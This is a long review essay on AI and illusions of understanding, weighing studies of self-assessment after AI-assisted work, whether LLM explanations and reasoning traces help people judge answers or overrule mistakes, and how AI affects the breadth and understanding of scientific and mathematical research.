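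An essay written without tools is a fair guide to the writer's knowledge, because people who know little about a subject usually write essays that show it. With AI, the same people can hand in excellent essays. Monica Maier (2026) makes a similar argument in *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, and adds that AI-assisted work is most misleading when people cannot explain it or reproduce it alone. Neither paper reports new data, so both are best read as proposals to test.

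The school experiment fits Koch's account fairly well. Students who used GPT Base got better practice grades but learned less, and they didn't notice that they had learned less. Koch also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed that way after the AI was gone. This is some evidence that an AI's confidence can affect how people see their own abilities.

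The experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, which Koch calls the central evidence, support the proposal less well. The four-point overestimate was of the score people had achieved with ChatGPT. That estimate should rise when ChatGPT improves the score, and in the second experiment it rose by about the right amount. Koch's argument depends on how people rate their ability without AI, and when the researchers asked about that, people gave the same answer before and after using ChatGPT. People who worked without AI were also just as overconfident, so that comparison doesn't suggest that ChatGPT made self-ratings less accurate.

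Two later experiments also count against a general effect. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practiced fractions, and those with AI were not significantly worse at predicting their unaided test scores than those without it. Every group did better than it expected. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI did better on a test than students without it, and still did better a week later, but they did not rate their knowledge any higher. The paper raises the concern that students with access may have been more likely to break the rules on the first test. If people judged themselves by what AI helps them produce, these students should have felt that they knew more, but they seem not to have noticed a real gain.

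Koch predicts that people will judge themselves more accurately if they have expertise, feedback from elsewhere or time to reflect, and less accurately if their confidence comes mainly from fluent output. This could explain why the developers noticed more than the school students did. These conditions also make the proposal hard to refute, because a researcher who finds an accurate group can say afterwards that it must have had some other source of feedback. To test the proposal fairly, researchers would have to specify in advance what information people have for judging themselves. For instance, they could have some people practice with AI and others without it, give everyone one problem to solve without AI, tell half of each group how they did, and then ask everyone to predict their score on an unaided test. If Koch is right, the people who got no feedback should overestimate their scores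 by more, and the difference should be larger among those who had practiced with AI.

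## Do explanations of an AI system's answers help people judge them?

An AI system can explain its answer so that people can spot bad reasons and reject wrong answers. In experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to accept an answer, but have less often made them better at judging whether it is right. Explanations seem to help most when they contain something the reader can check, though it is hard to tell in advance which ones do.

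An explanation can be about why an answer is right or about why the system gave it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 391 is prime, and it replies that it isn't, because 17 × 23 = 391. This explains why the answer is right, which anyone can check by multiplying, but not why the chatbot gave it. The chatbot may have worked out the factors first, or it may have learned from its training text that 391 isn't prime and found the factors afterwards. Which of these happened doesn't affect the answer about 391, but it matters to someone deciding whether to trust the chatbot about 397.

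### Plausible but not faithful

An explanation of a system's answer is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing or it resembles their own reasoning. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that LLMs' explanations of their own answers are highly plausible but questionably faithful. An LLM generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without access to the internal process that produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

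In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one model, DeepSeek R1, answer difficult exam questions. Some participants saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering. Others saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. V3 had not produced the answer, so it could only offer a plausible account of how R1 reached it. But participants said in 83% of cases that V3's argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's trace. The trace may not have been faithful to R1's actual process either, but the higher rating for V3's argument can't be due to information about that process.

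Faithfulness matters most to people who want to act on the system's reasons. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects Lena's loan application and gives her credit card debt as the reason. She pays it off and applies again, but the system rejects her again because it had relied on how recently she changed jobs. The explanation misled her, even though her debt may have been a good reason to refuse the loan.

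Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is true for Lena but too strong as a general rule. If a chatbot correctly explains why 17 × 23 is 391, a person can safely use that explanation even if the chatbot found the answer another way.

### Explaining a loan system

Before chatbots, explanations of AI systems were often numbers or charts rather than prose. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether such explanations produce an illusion of explanatory depth. To their knowledge, this was the first systematic test. Participants played lenders on a fictional website, where an AI system predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment.

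The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method for showing how much each fact the system used contributed to a single prediction. It starts from the average risk, here 32%, and adds or subtracts percentage points for each fact to reach the prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 points.

Readers can easily draw the wrong general rule from such numbers. Suppose a system adds 20 points of risk only for people who are self-employed and also have a bad credit record. If both traits are rare, SHAP will attribute about 10 points to each for a borrower who has both. A reader might conclude that self-employment always adds 10 points, when on its own it adds nothing.

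The experiment had 40 participants who worked with a moderator on a video call and 107 crowd workers who worked alone. The crowd workers first studied predictions without explanations. Both groups explored the SHAP explanations, wrote their own account of how the system made its predictions, and answered eight questions about what it would predict. They then saw how many they had got right. Everyone rated their understanding after each stage.

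| Average self-rating (1 to 7) | Moderated | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Chromik and colleagues conclude that non-technical users are prone to the illusion. The results from the moderated group support this fairly well. Their ratings fell by 0.65 points after they wrote their accounts, much more than the ratings of people in Meyers and colleagues' study who only copied out a text. But the crowd workers' ratings hardly changed until they saw their results. The drop after that is weaker evidence of an illusion, because anyone who learns that they got three questions out of eight right will probably lower their rating. The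 crowd workers also spent less time writing, about seven minutes rather than eleven, and may not have tried hard enough to discover what they didn't know.

Answering the test questions did not lower the average rating in either group. Someone guessing a borrower's predicted risk can always pick a number, and nothing shows them if it's wrong.

The moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing, so the participants had learned something about the system. These scores are low, but most questions required choosing one of five ranges of risk, and a near miss counted as wrong. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether SHAP improved their understanding as well as their ratings. Much of the crowd workers' felt understanding was there before they saw any explanation. They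 averaged 4.33 after looking at bare predictions for a few minutes, on a scale where a 4 meant that they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested written explanations on 125 high school graduates. The questions came from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges and were too hard for most participants to solve. Each person saw eight of R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw some kind of explanation.

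| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. It says that only arguments both for and against an answer really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

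The results don't fully support this. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But people who saw full traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they distinguished between the two as well as people who saw arguments for and against. All four kinds of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than no explanation did. People who saw arguments for and against were the least likely to accept wrong answers, which matters if a wrong answer could do serious harm. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference from the group with no explanation could easily be due to chance.

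Participants also said how well they knew each problem. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answer correctly.

| What people saw with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
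| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the solution did not need an explanation, and arguments for and against may even have confused them. But the problems were so hard that this column is probably based on few judgments. The largest gain was among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. They may have known too little to judge the answer on their own, but enough to follow an argument and find a mistake in it.

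More surprisingly, some explanations helped people who could not solve the problem at all. They did about as well as guessing when they saw only the answer, but were right 59% of the time when they saw a full trace. Perhaps a trace that keeps changing direction suggests that the answer is wrong, even to someone who can't follow the physics. Participants accepted 36% of the answers when they found the trace unhelpful, and judged 67% correctly. They accepted 87% when they found it helpful, and judged 56% correctly. These figures are only suggestive, because people may have called a trace unhelpful after deciding that the answer was wrong. But if traces do reveal errors in this way, polishing an explanation could remove useful signs that the answer is wrong.

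A larger experiment found no benefit from traces. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the Law School Admission Test, with help from models that got half of them wrong. People who saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning did no better than those who saw only its answer, but they trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. Those who saw full traces did worse. However, the full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and people had to press a button to see its final answer, so the length of the traces may not be why they did worse. All three groups greatly overestimated their scores.

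Fernandes and colleagues had people solve problems, while Palod and colleagues had them judge finished answers. Palod's groups had only 25 people each, so the benefit of full traces needs confirming.

### Confidence without new information

An explanation can also put into words what the reader has already seen as numbers. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (*Quality Without Usefulness*, 2026) tested this with a system that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP values into short narratives of a kind that had earlier scored highly for quality. The same two models then acted as the readers, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

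In one task, the model readers estimated how far off a forecast was. All saw the SHAP values and the system's past accuracy. Some also saw a narrative about that week's forecast, and others saw one about a different week.

| | No narrative | Correct narrative | Narrative about another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

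The correct narratives raised confidence slightly but did not significantly improve accuracy. The mismatched narratives seemed to raise confidence almost as much, though that increase was just short of statistical significance (p = .051). Human readers might have noticed the mismatch more easily or been more impressed by the fluent text.

The narratives were most harmful when the data was wrong. Lukassen and colleagues altered the electricity figures for earlier weeks so that they no longer suited the season, which made the system's forecasts unreliable. The model readers recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. The narratives faithfully described how the system had used the false figures without indicating that the figures made no sense, so even a faithful explanation can make a bad prediction look reasonable.

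### Do explanations stop people correcting a model?

In September 2026, Wright reported in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that people who read an AI system's reasons became less likely to overrule its mistakes. The finding comes from a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for a health innovation challenge run by MIT Solve. Wright calls the evaluators experienced, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute says 156 of them were not experts.

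Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an LLM's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who had AI were 19% more likely to follow its recommendation, especially when it was to reject a proposal. The written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendation.

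Wright quotes a stronger claim from a later version of the paper, that the reasons "suppress productive overrides", meaning that people less often reject the model's advice when they would be right to. As a result, evaluators turned down more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The panel's opinion is a sensible standard, but nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed.

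*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports more mixed results. Written reasons made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion, evaluators who engaged more deeply with that recommendation overruled it more often, especially if they had seen reasons. More careful evaluators may overrule the AI more often anyway, so the reasons did not necessarily cause this.

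Still, the difference between the two kinds of criteria makes sense. If the AI rejects a proposal for lacking a budget, an evaluator can check whether it has one. If the AI rejects it for not being original enough, the evaluator has little to check that judgment against and may accept it because the explanation is well written.

### Something to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general theory that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI system claims that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the system or solve the maze themselves. If the system highlights a path, they can check whether it crosses a wall. But if the system claims that there is no way through, no highlighted path can prove it.

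In this theory, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful. The highlighted path is just as useful even if the system found it by luck. Faithful explanations may serve a different purpose, helping developers find faults in a system or predict how it will behave elsewhere.

Fok lists 29 earlier tests of whether people with AI explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. They did in all five tests where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They appeared to in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people might have done as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. Most of the 24 used explanations that showed which words or facts had influenced the AI. Such an explanation might show that the AI judged a review fake because of the word "amazing", which doesn't tell the reader whether the review is fake.

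The pattern is almost too neat, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They counted expert-written explanations of LSAT questions as impossible to verify, which looks doubtful. A reader can compare an argument about a short passage with the passage itself, so these explanations seem easier to check than most.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) later used the same expert explanations. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong.

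| What people saw with the answer | Score | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The model's stated probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped people both accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. If the explanations had only been persuasive, people should have accepted more of the wrong answers too. People who saw the explanations scored higher than the 60% they would have got by copying every answer, but they still left more than half of ChatGPT's mistakes uncorrected.

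The same team found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. They had 27 people answer each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

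The theory can account for this difference, since it is hard to check a written explanation of a visual puzzle when the reader has to turn the words back into shapes. But the models and explanations also differed between the two tasks, and the LSAT groups had only 20 people each. The logic problems used by Fernandes and colleagues were also written arguments, yet a summary of GPT-5's reasoning did not help a much larger group solve them. An account of how a model worked through a problem may be less useful than an argument for its answer, or the gain in the smaller LSAT experiment may have been partly luck.

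Cohen and colleagues have become more cautious. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox", then changed the title and dropped the word "persuasion" in August. People had corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes on visual puzzles when they saw a written explanation, compared with 37.5% when they saw probabilities, but the revised paper reports that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055).

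To test the theory fairly, researchers would need to determine which explanations are checkable before they run the experiment. They could ask a separate group of people to confirm or refute each explanation's main claim using only the material in front of them. If the theory is right, the explanations this group could check should be the ones that help other people judge the AI's answers.

### Checks that miss the error

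Readers can also check an explanation's logic without checking the claims it starts from. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people often found an LLM's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. One possible reason is that a valid argument can start from a false claim. Suppose a chatbot argues that 391 is prime because no whole number from 2 to 19 divides it. The conclusion follows from the claim, since 391 would have a factor in that range if it weren't prime, but the claim is false because 17 divides 391. Readers who check only the logic will miss this error, and may feel surer of the conclusion because the logic holds.

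Whether a reader can check the facts depends on what they know. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study of people diagnosing skin diseases with LLM-based help. Non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors. If an explanation mentions a raised border, for example, a clinician can look for one in the photograph and knows which diseases it would suggest. Someone without training might see the border too, but would have to rely on the AI to interpret it.

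Even people who can check an explanation may not bother. SmarterArticles describes five maze studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total. The studies suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. How much participants over-relied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. A highlighted path can help even a hurried reader because it takes seconds to follow. A page of reasoning takes longer to check, so the same reader may respond to it the same way whether it is correct or nonsense.

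## Can AI leave scientists producing more and understanding less?

Scientists who use AI publish more papers than scientists who don't, and papers that use AI cover a slightly narrower range of topics. Nobody has measured whether these scientists understand less as a result, or whether they would notice if they did. The argument that AI gives scientists an illusion of understanding is mostly reasoning, and only some of its steps are based on experiments.

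The clearest examples of results without understanding come from mathematics, where AI systems can now produce correct proofs that no person has yet understood. But mathematicians usually know which proofs they haven't understood, so they aren't necessarily under an illusion of understanding.

### Four roles for AI

Anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist M. J. Crockett set out the reasoning in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They analyzed recent papers in which researchers discussed how AI could improve science, and sorted the researchers' hopes into four roles for AI.

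| Role | Stage of research | What researchers hope AI will do |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Planning a study | Search and summarize more literature than anyone can read, and suggest hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Collecting data | Generate data that would be slow or expensive to collect, such as answers from simulated survey participants |
| Quant | Analyzing data | Find patterns in datasets that are too large or complex for people |
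| Arbiter | Peer review | Judge papers and proposals, and predict which findings other labs could replicate |

Using AI in one role creates work for the others. A lab that simulates 10,000 survey participants needs a Quant to analyze their answers, and the resulting papers give Arbiters more to review and Oracles more to summarize. In every role, researchers hope that AI will make science more productive and less biased. Messeri and Crockett take these benefits seriously and don't want to keep AI out of science, but they worry about what happens when scientists trust an AI tool as they would a colleague.

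Scientific work seems to encourage trust in AI. In experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, when it needed careful reasoning, or when human bias would be unwelcome. They also trusted it more when they had too much to do or the task was hard. Scientists often describe AI tools as partners with superhuman abilities, and people tend to defer to anyone who seems to understand a subject deeply. AI tools also tend to give simple, broad or numerical answers, which people may find satisfying, though the evidence that they prefer simple ones is mixed.

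These findings are about people in general. A chemist who has spent years catching faulty readings may be slower to trust a new tool, and Messeri and Crockett leave open whether expertise protects scientists.

### Three illusions

Messeri and Crockett expect misplaced trust to produce three illusions: of explanatory depth, exploratory breadth and objectivity.

Scientists can fall for the illusion of explanatory depth by mistaking prediction for explanation. Suppose Ana trains a Quant on hospital records, and it predicts with 97% accuracy which patients will develop sepsis. She may feel that she understands sepsis better. But the model may rely on how often nurses checked each patient, which reflects the nurses' worry but doesn't explain the infection.

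People can make this mistake even when they do the calculations themselves. Richard Shiffrin, Stephen Stigler and Frank Keil give an example in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. In the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was most probable. Newton calculated the right answer but explained it wrongly, and his explanation would have given wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

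The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that scientists are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help them test. Convenient methods have shaped research before. When social scientists began running more studies online, they came to rely more on questionnaires than on observing behavior, because questionnaires are easier to run online. Messeri and Crockett compare a science that relies too much on one approach to a farm that grows only one crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests.

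The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. Suppose researchers ask a Surrogate how farmers in Bolivia would respond to a new insurance scheme. Its answers will reflect its developers' choices and its training text, which may include little that Bolivian farmers wrote. Researchers who think the tool is neutral may see no need to ask any farmers.

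The steps of this argument have very different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People trust AI more with tasks that resemble research | Experiments, though on people in general |
| People mistake what others know, or what they can look up, for their own understanding | Experiments, some of which later findings have called into question |
| Scientists mistake an accurate model for an explanation | Known errors in research that uses machine learning, but no ratings of scientists' felt understanding |
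| AI leads scientists to study a narrower range of questions | A prediction in 2024, which other researchers have since partly tested |
| Scientists don't notice the narrowing | Conjecture |
| Scientists treat AI as neutral and look for fewer points of view | Scientists' published hopes for AI, but the effect on their work is conjecture |

Messeri and Crockett predict that the illusions of breadth and objectivity will arise if AI use in science becomes widespread.

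### Would more accurate models help?

Messeri and Crockett argue that neither more sophisticated models nor preventing false output will remove these illusions. The illusions come from how scientists decide whom to trust and which questions to ask, and scientists can misjudge how well they understand a result even when it is correct. As AI tools become more humanlike, scientists may trust them more and the problem may grow.

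The argument is most convincing for explanatory depth. If Ana's model improves from 97% to 99.9% accuracy, she still won't know what causes sepsis, but she may feel more certain that she does. The argument is also fairly convincing for objectivity, because someone has to choose what goes into any model.

The argument is weaker for exploratory breadth. An AI system that could design and run new kinds of experiments would let scientists test more hypotheses, so AI could help with a larger share of all scientific questions. Better models would also directly fix some problems, such as the overly broad summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee found, which could mislead anyone who uses an LLM as an Oracle. An illusion of understanding also usually does less harm when the result is correct than when it is false.

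Messeri and Crockett think the risks are low when scientists use AI for routine tasks or for work they could do themselves, such as writing familiar kinds of code. But even expert users might narrow science as a whole if AI lets them publish faster, because research that suits AI could crowd out other research.

### More papers, slightly fewer topics

Two years later, Hao, Xu and colleagues provided data on this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). They analyzed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, by whether the researchers had used AI. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified 310,957 papers whose researchers had used AI, 0.75% of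 the total.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers converted each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These numbers act like coordinates on a map, with papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers then took a batch of *n* papers, averaged their positions to find the center *c*, and measured the distance from the center to the farthest paper:

*c* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

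knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. The knowledge extent is the distance from the papers' average position to the paper farthest from it.

| | With AI, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Expected time for a junior researcher to become a project leader | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
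| Junior researchers on a team | 1.99 instead of 2.89 |
| Knowledge extent of a batch of papers | 4.63% smaller |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% less |

The career advantages are large. The narrowing is small, but it appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI research clustered in topics with plentiful data, while a topic's earlier popularity and funding made almost no difference. This clustering could leave out questions about how natural phenomena began, because there is often little data on them.

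Hao and colleagues interpret the 22% figure as a sign that AI papers attract "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same popular problems without engaging with one another. A more harmless explanation may be that an AI paper often offers a tool, and someone who uses it to find tumors has no reason to cite someone who uses it to classify rocks. Hao and colleagues also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper, which fits this explanation.

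The comparison also doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, and adding AI papers to a field doesn't reduce its range of topics unless they replace papers on other topics. Any group of papers that share a method, such as electron microscopy, might also cover a narrower range than the rest of science. To find out whether AI is unusual, researchers could make the same comparison for other widely used tools.

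The researchers found similar career advantages when they compared scientists whose early careers were alike, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused these advantages. Most of their data predates LLMs, although the early results for LLMs look similar. They could also detect AI use only from a paper's title and abstract. Someone who has a chatbot summarize the literature is unlikely to mention it there, so the data probably offers little evidence about Oracles.

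Even if AI does narrow research, scientists have an illusion of exploratory breadth only if they don't notice the narrowing. Hao and colleagues didn't ask scientists what they believed. Researchers could test this by asking people in a field to estimate how its range of topics has changed over ten years, then comparing their answers with the measured change.

There is also evidence that AI can broaden research. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied research before and after the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They have so far found no such shift in early drug development.

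This is compatible with the findings of Hao and colleagues. If AI research concentrates on topics with plentiful data, an AI system that supplies missing data can make neglected topics easier to study. AlphaFold doesn't seem to have made scientists stop checking either, since they still determine protein structures by experiment at about the same rate.

### Do all scientists have illusions of understanding?

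Messeri and Crockett worry that AI will give scientists new illusions of understanding. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue in a 2026 essay in *Computational Brain & Behavior* that scientists already have such illusions about almost everything, including their simplest tools. The journal also published replies from other psychologists.

Their main example is linear regression, a method for finding the straight line that best fits a set of data points. To relate the price of a steer to its weight, for example, a researcher might write:

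*y* = *ax* + *b* + *s*

Here *y* is the price, *x* the weight, *a* the slope of the line, *b* its height where *x* is zero, and *s* the random deviation of each steer's price from the line. The usual method is to choose the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared deviations. The line makes it easy to predict a steer's price from its weight, but explaining a pattern in data can be much harder.

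One difficulty is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The essay includes Canadian figures from the 1970s on the average number of children per family.

| Language spoken at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

French-speaking families were larger than English-speaking families both inside and outside Quebec, but smaller in Canada as a whole. This is because families in Quebec were smaller, and 85.3% of French-speaking families lived there, compared with 6.1% of English-speaking families. Someone who saw only the last column might try to explain why English speakers have more children.

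Experts still disagree about another example, which the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967. Suppose the boys at a school average 60 kg and the girls 50 kg, at both the start and the end of the year. One statistician concludes that neither group changed. Another compares boys and girls who started at 55 kg and finds that the boys end the year heavier, at perhaps 57 kg to the girls' 53 kg. This happens because a 55 kg boy is light for a boy and a 55 kg girl is heavy for a girl, and both tend to move toward their own group's average.

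Lord thought it absurd to conclude that boys gain more weight than girls, but respected statisticians have defended that conclusion ever since. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil agree with Lord. They point out that running the same analysis backwards, from the end of the year to the start, would also show boys gaining more.

These examples show that experts can find simple methods confusing. But nobody asked the experts to rate their understanding and then tested it, so we can't tell from these examples whether they overestimate it. Some of the disagreement over Lord's example may also come from people answering different causal questions.

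Heck (2026) objects to the word "illusion" in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*. All explanations are incomplete, but a scientist who knows this is under no illusion. Heck would keep the term for cases such as scientists ignoring evidence against their explanation or not realizing how limited its scope is. This seems right, since an engineer who uses Newton's theory of gravity, knowing that Einstein's is more accurate, has an incomplete theory but hasn't misjudged anything.

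Heck recommends two ways to expose real illusions. One is to express a theory as a formal model, a set of equations that makes precise predictions. Writing the equations can reveal hidden assumptions, and a failed prediction can show where the theory stops working. The other is preregistration, which stops researchers from forgetting what they expected or convincing themselves they expected the result all along.

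Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil are warier of formal models. They think a model that predicts well can strengthen an illusion, because people take its accuracy as a sign that they understand the cause. Heck partly answers this by insisting that researchers test models in new conditions. Newton's explanation of the dice would have failed such a test, because it gave wrong answers to slightly different problems.

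However, these methods test theories, not researchers' understanding of them. Suppose an LLM writes a formal model of memory that correctly predicts the results of ten new experiments. The model has passed Heck's tests, but the psychologist who published it may be unable to explain why it works. Preregistration would still reveal a failed prediction. But Heck also values it because it makes researchers think through the mechanism in advance, and they could lose that benefit if an LLM did the thinking for them.

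### What delegation to LLMs might add

Cruz's reply to the essay, unlike Heck's, discusses LLMs. Cruz accepts that some illusions are unavoidable in research but argues that scientists who delegate their thinking to LLMs risk adding avoidable ones. Cruz makes claims about both what LLMs can do and how they affect their users.

Cruz argues that LLMs extend patterns from their training data, which makes them less useful for tasks that require high accuracy or original solutions. Cruz also argues that LLMs can't think, because thinking depends on logical consistency and LLMs produce contradictions without detecting them.

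Cruz published this in April 2026, and results in mathematics have since made much of it outdated. LLMs have solved major open problems, which requires both originality and accuracy. A long proof must also be consistent, because one contradiction can ruin it. LLMs still make mistakes, but their design evidently doesn't prevent them from producing new and consistent arguments. Whether this counts as thinking depends partly on how one defines thinking.

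Cruz's main claim about users doesn't depend on AI being wrong, because people get better at thinking with practice and worse without it. Calculators may have weakened people's mental arithmetic, but the rules of arithmetic are easy to look up, and calculators free up time for harder problems. LLMs can take over the harder problems too. If they become more reliable, scientists will probably delegate more to them and get less practice.

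There is little direct evidence that this is happening to scientists. Cruz relies on the general principle of "use it or lose it" and on experiments with other groups, such as students and programmers.

One of Cruz's examples does depend on AI errors. Someone who asks an LLM about Lord's paradox might get a different answer each time, with invented evidence that a non-expert would struggle to detect. A better model should invent less evidence. But statisticians disagree about Lord's paradox, so a reader who gets only one side's argument could still conclude that the matter is settled.

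### Proofs before understanding

In September 2026, an AI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that this should have been one of the most exciting weeks in mathematics. Instead, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration of concern. Howlett writes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration reflected growing alarm among mathematicians.

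Terence Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted the declaration on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that LLMs can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using these problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sign that someone had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then studied the idea, gave talks on it and simplified it until students could learn it from a textbook.

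The medallists say that companies often rush to announce AI solutions before anyone has written them up properly or identified the new methods. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas, but they give no measurements to support this prediction.

A program such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from accepted rules. People still need to confirm that the formal version of the theorem matches what they meant.

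Successfully checking a formal proof shows that the theorem is true but doesn't identify the idea that makes the proof work. In Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, the idea is to multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one. None of the listed primes divides the result, so the list must be missing at least one. A reader who understands this can try the same trick on other problems. A formal proof of 100,000 lines may contain an equally useful idea that someone still has to find.

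Mathematicians have argued since at least the 1970s, long before LLMs, about machine proofs too long for any person to verify. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil mention this debate and also quote John von Neumann, who told a struggling student that in mathematics "you don't understand things, you just get used to them".

### Do mathematicians know what they haven't understood?

Suppose Priya, who works in number theory, reads that an AI system has proved a theorem in her field and that Lean has accepted the proof. She believes the theorem but can't say why it is true. She knows this, so she has no illusion of understanding. The 25 medallists are similarly aware of the lack of understanding they are complaining about.

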